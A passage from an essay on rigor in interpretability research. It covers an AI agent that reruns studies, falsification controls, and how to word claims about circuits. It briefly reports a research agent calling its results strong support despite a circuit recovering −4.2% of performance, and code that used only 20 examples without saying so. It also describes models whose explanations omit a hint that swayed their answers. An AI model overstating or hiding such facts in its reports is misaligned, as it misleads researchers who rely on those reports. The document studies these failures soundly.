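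The exact counts are uncertain because only one person coded the ten papers, and the two people who coded the larger set of 30 often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 for whether a paper stated its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it relied on a score instead. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers relied on a score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

A paper's text also can't show whether its code works as described. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research and checks it against a list of questions. They tried it on 30 projects: ten repositories by human researchers, ten attempts by a second AI agent to replicate known results (including greater-than), and ten open-ended investigations by that second agent.

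More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one problem with consistency or with following the instructions. The checklist included minor faults such as duplicated code, and a project failed an item if it failed in any of three runs, so these figures don't show that most of the findings were false. AI agents produced two thirds of the projects, so the totals are weak evidence about human researchers in particular.

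Some individual failures were serious. In a replication of IOI, the research agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the code calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this. It was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. One repository from human researchers lacked the code for two sets of published experiments.

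Bai and colleagues also had human experts check the projects. The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and another 51 they missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so a larger panel might have missed fewer. The full agent agreed with the experts over 80% of the time, while versions that couldn't run the code averaged about 45%. A reader who can't rerun everything could start with the main faithfulness score and check how many prompts went into it.

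### A control for each step of the argument

Rerunning the code shows whether a result is repeatable, but a repeatable result can still have another explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard that pairs each kind of evidence with a control that could prove the inference wrong:

| Evidence | Another explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of an effect | These components matter to almost everything | Other components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance, should recover less |
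| Moving activations from one run to another changes the output | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations that carry a different value should have a different effect, and neutral ones should have little |
| A direction in the activations predicts some variable | The model represents the variable but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to shuffled labels should have a smaller effect |

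The evidence is then the difference between the real effect and the control's effect. This comparison is stricter than only checking that the circuit has little effect on unrelated tasks, because each control tests one inference.

Eftekharizadeh tested the standard on models that explained their own answers. Adding a hint to the prompt that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. The models rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the hint still influenced the computation behind the explanation.

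In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the hint had named. Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than changing them along random directions with similar geometry. But directions fitted to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of this effect, so most of it had nothing to do with which option the hint named. A researcher who had compared the direction only with random ones would have missed this and reported a success.

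A failed control doesn't show that the hint has no influence, because the hint might act through a route that the experiment didn't test. Eftekharizadeh therefore allows only the conclusion "not established". Similarly, if a number-comparison circuit fails to transfer to a new task, a researcher can't conclude that the model has no general mechanism for comparing numbers.

The second control would suit the greater-than circuit. Suppose a researcher takes the output of its attention heads on a sentence about 1745 and inserts it into the sentence about 1732. If the heads carry the start year, GPT-2 small should favour endings above 45. Output from a sentence about 1771 should move the boundary to 71, and output from a sentence with no year should blur the boundary without moving it to a particular number.

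### Wording the claim

The evidence a claim about a circuit needs depends on its verb. A faithfulness score is enough to support the claim that a circuit "recovers" a behaviour. Saying that the model "relies on" the circuit also requires ablating the circuit while the rest of the model runs normally. "Carries" and "computes" require changing a value inside the circuit and correctly predicting the new output, as in the example with 1745. "The circuit" suggests that there is only one, so "a circuit" is safer unless the researcher has looked for alternatives.

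It also helps to state the model, the type of prompt and the main failure in the abstract, because many readers won't get to the limitations section. For the greater-than task, the most useful failure to include would be the one on the sentence that gives the war's end before its start.

### What to expect of exploratory work

Someone studying a new behaviour often doesn't yet know which controls will matter, and running all of them could take longer than finding the circuit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A first study can rarely meet all three demands, and researchers haven't agreed on one standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, proposes another framework, with five dimensions.

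Adding "on these prompts" narrows a claim without requiring extra experiments, and Hanna and colleagues could have put their poster's wording in the abstract without changing anything else. Eftekharizadeh's standard also lets researchers explore with any method on one part of the data, as long as they fix their choices before looking at the final test data and analyse those data only once.

This reply is right about the cost of experiments, but the objection still holds in three respects. First, narrow claims can attract less attention. A paper about predicting later years in one sentence template will probably interest fewer people than one about mathematical ability, so modest claims would become common only if reviewers and conferences valued them. Second, Lin and Liu exempt papers that only describe what they found, but this doesn't help much in circuit research. "Patching these heads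 changes the answer" is already a causal claim, so even exploratory work needs a sensible comparison and a random control. Third, strict pass-or-fail rules would discard useful results. All four circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained models failed the equivalence test, including some that taught researchers a good deal.

Bold guesses also belong in exploratory papers. Hanna and colleagues found the limits of their circuit because they wondered whether it was general and tried other prompts. A researcher can label such a guess as a guess and name a test that could refute it: "We suspect that these components also compare ages. If so, ablating them should make a model worse at telling which of two people is older, but not at telling which of them is 52."
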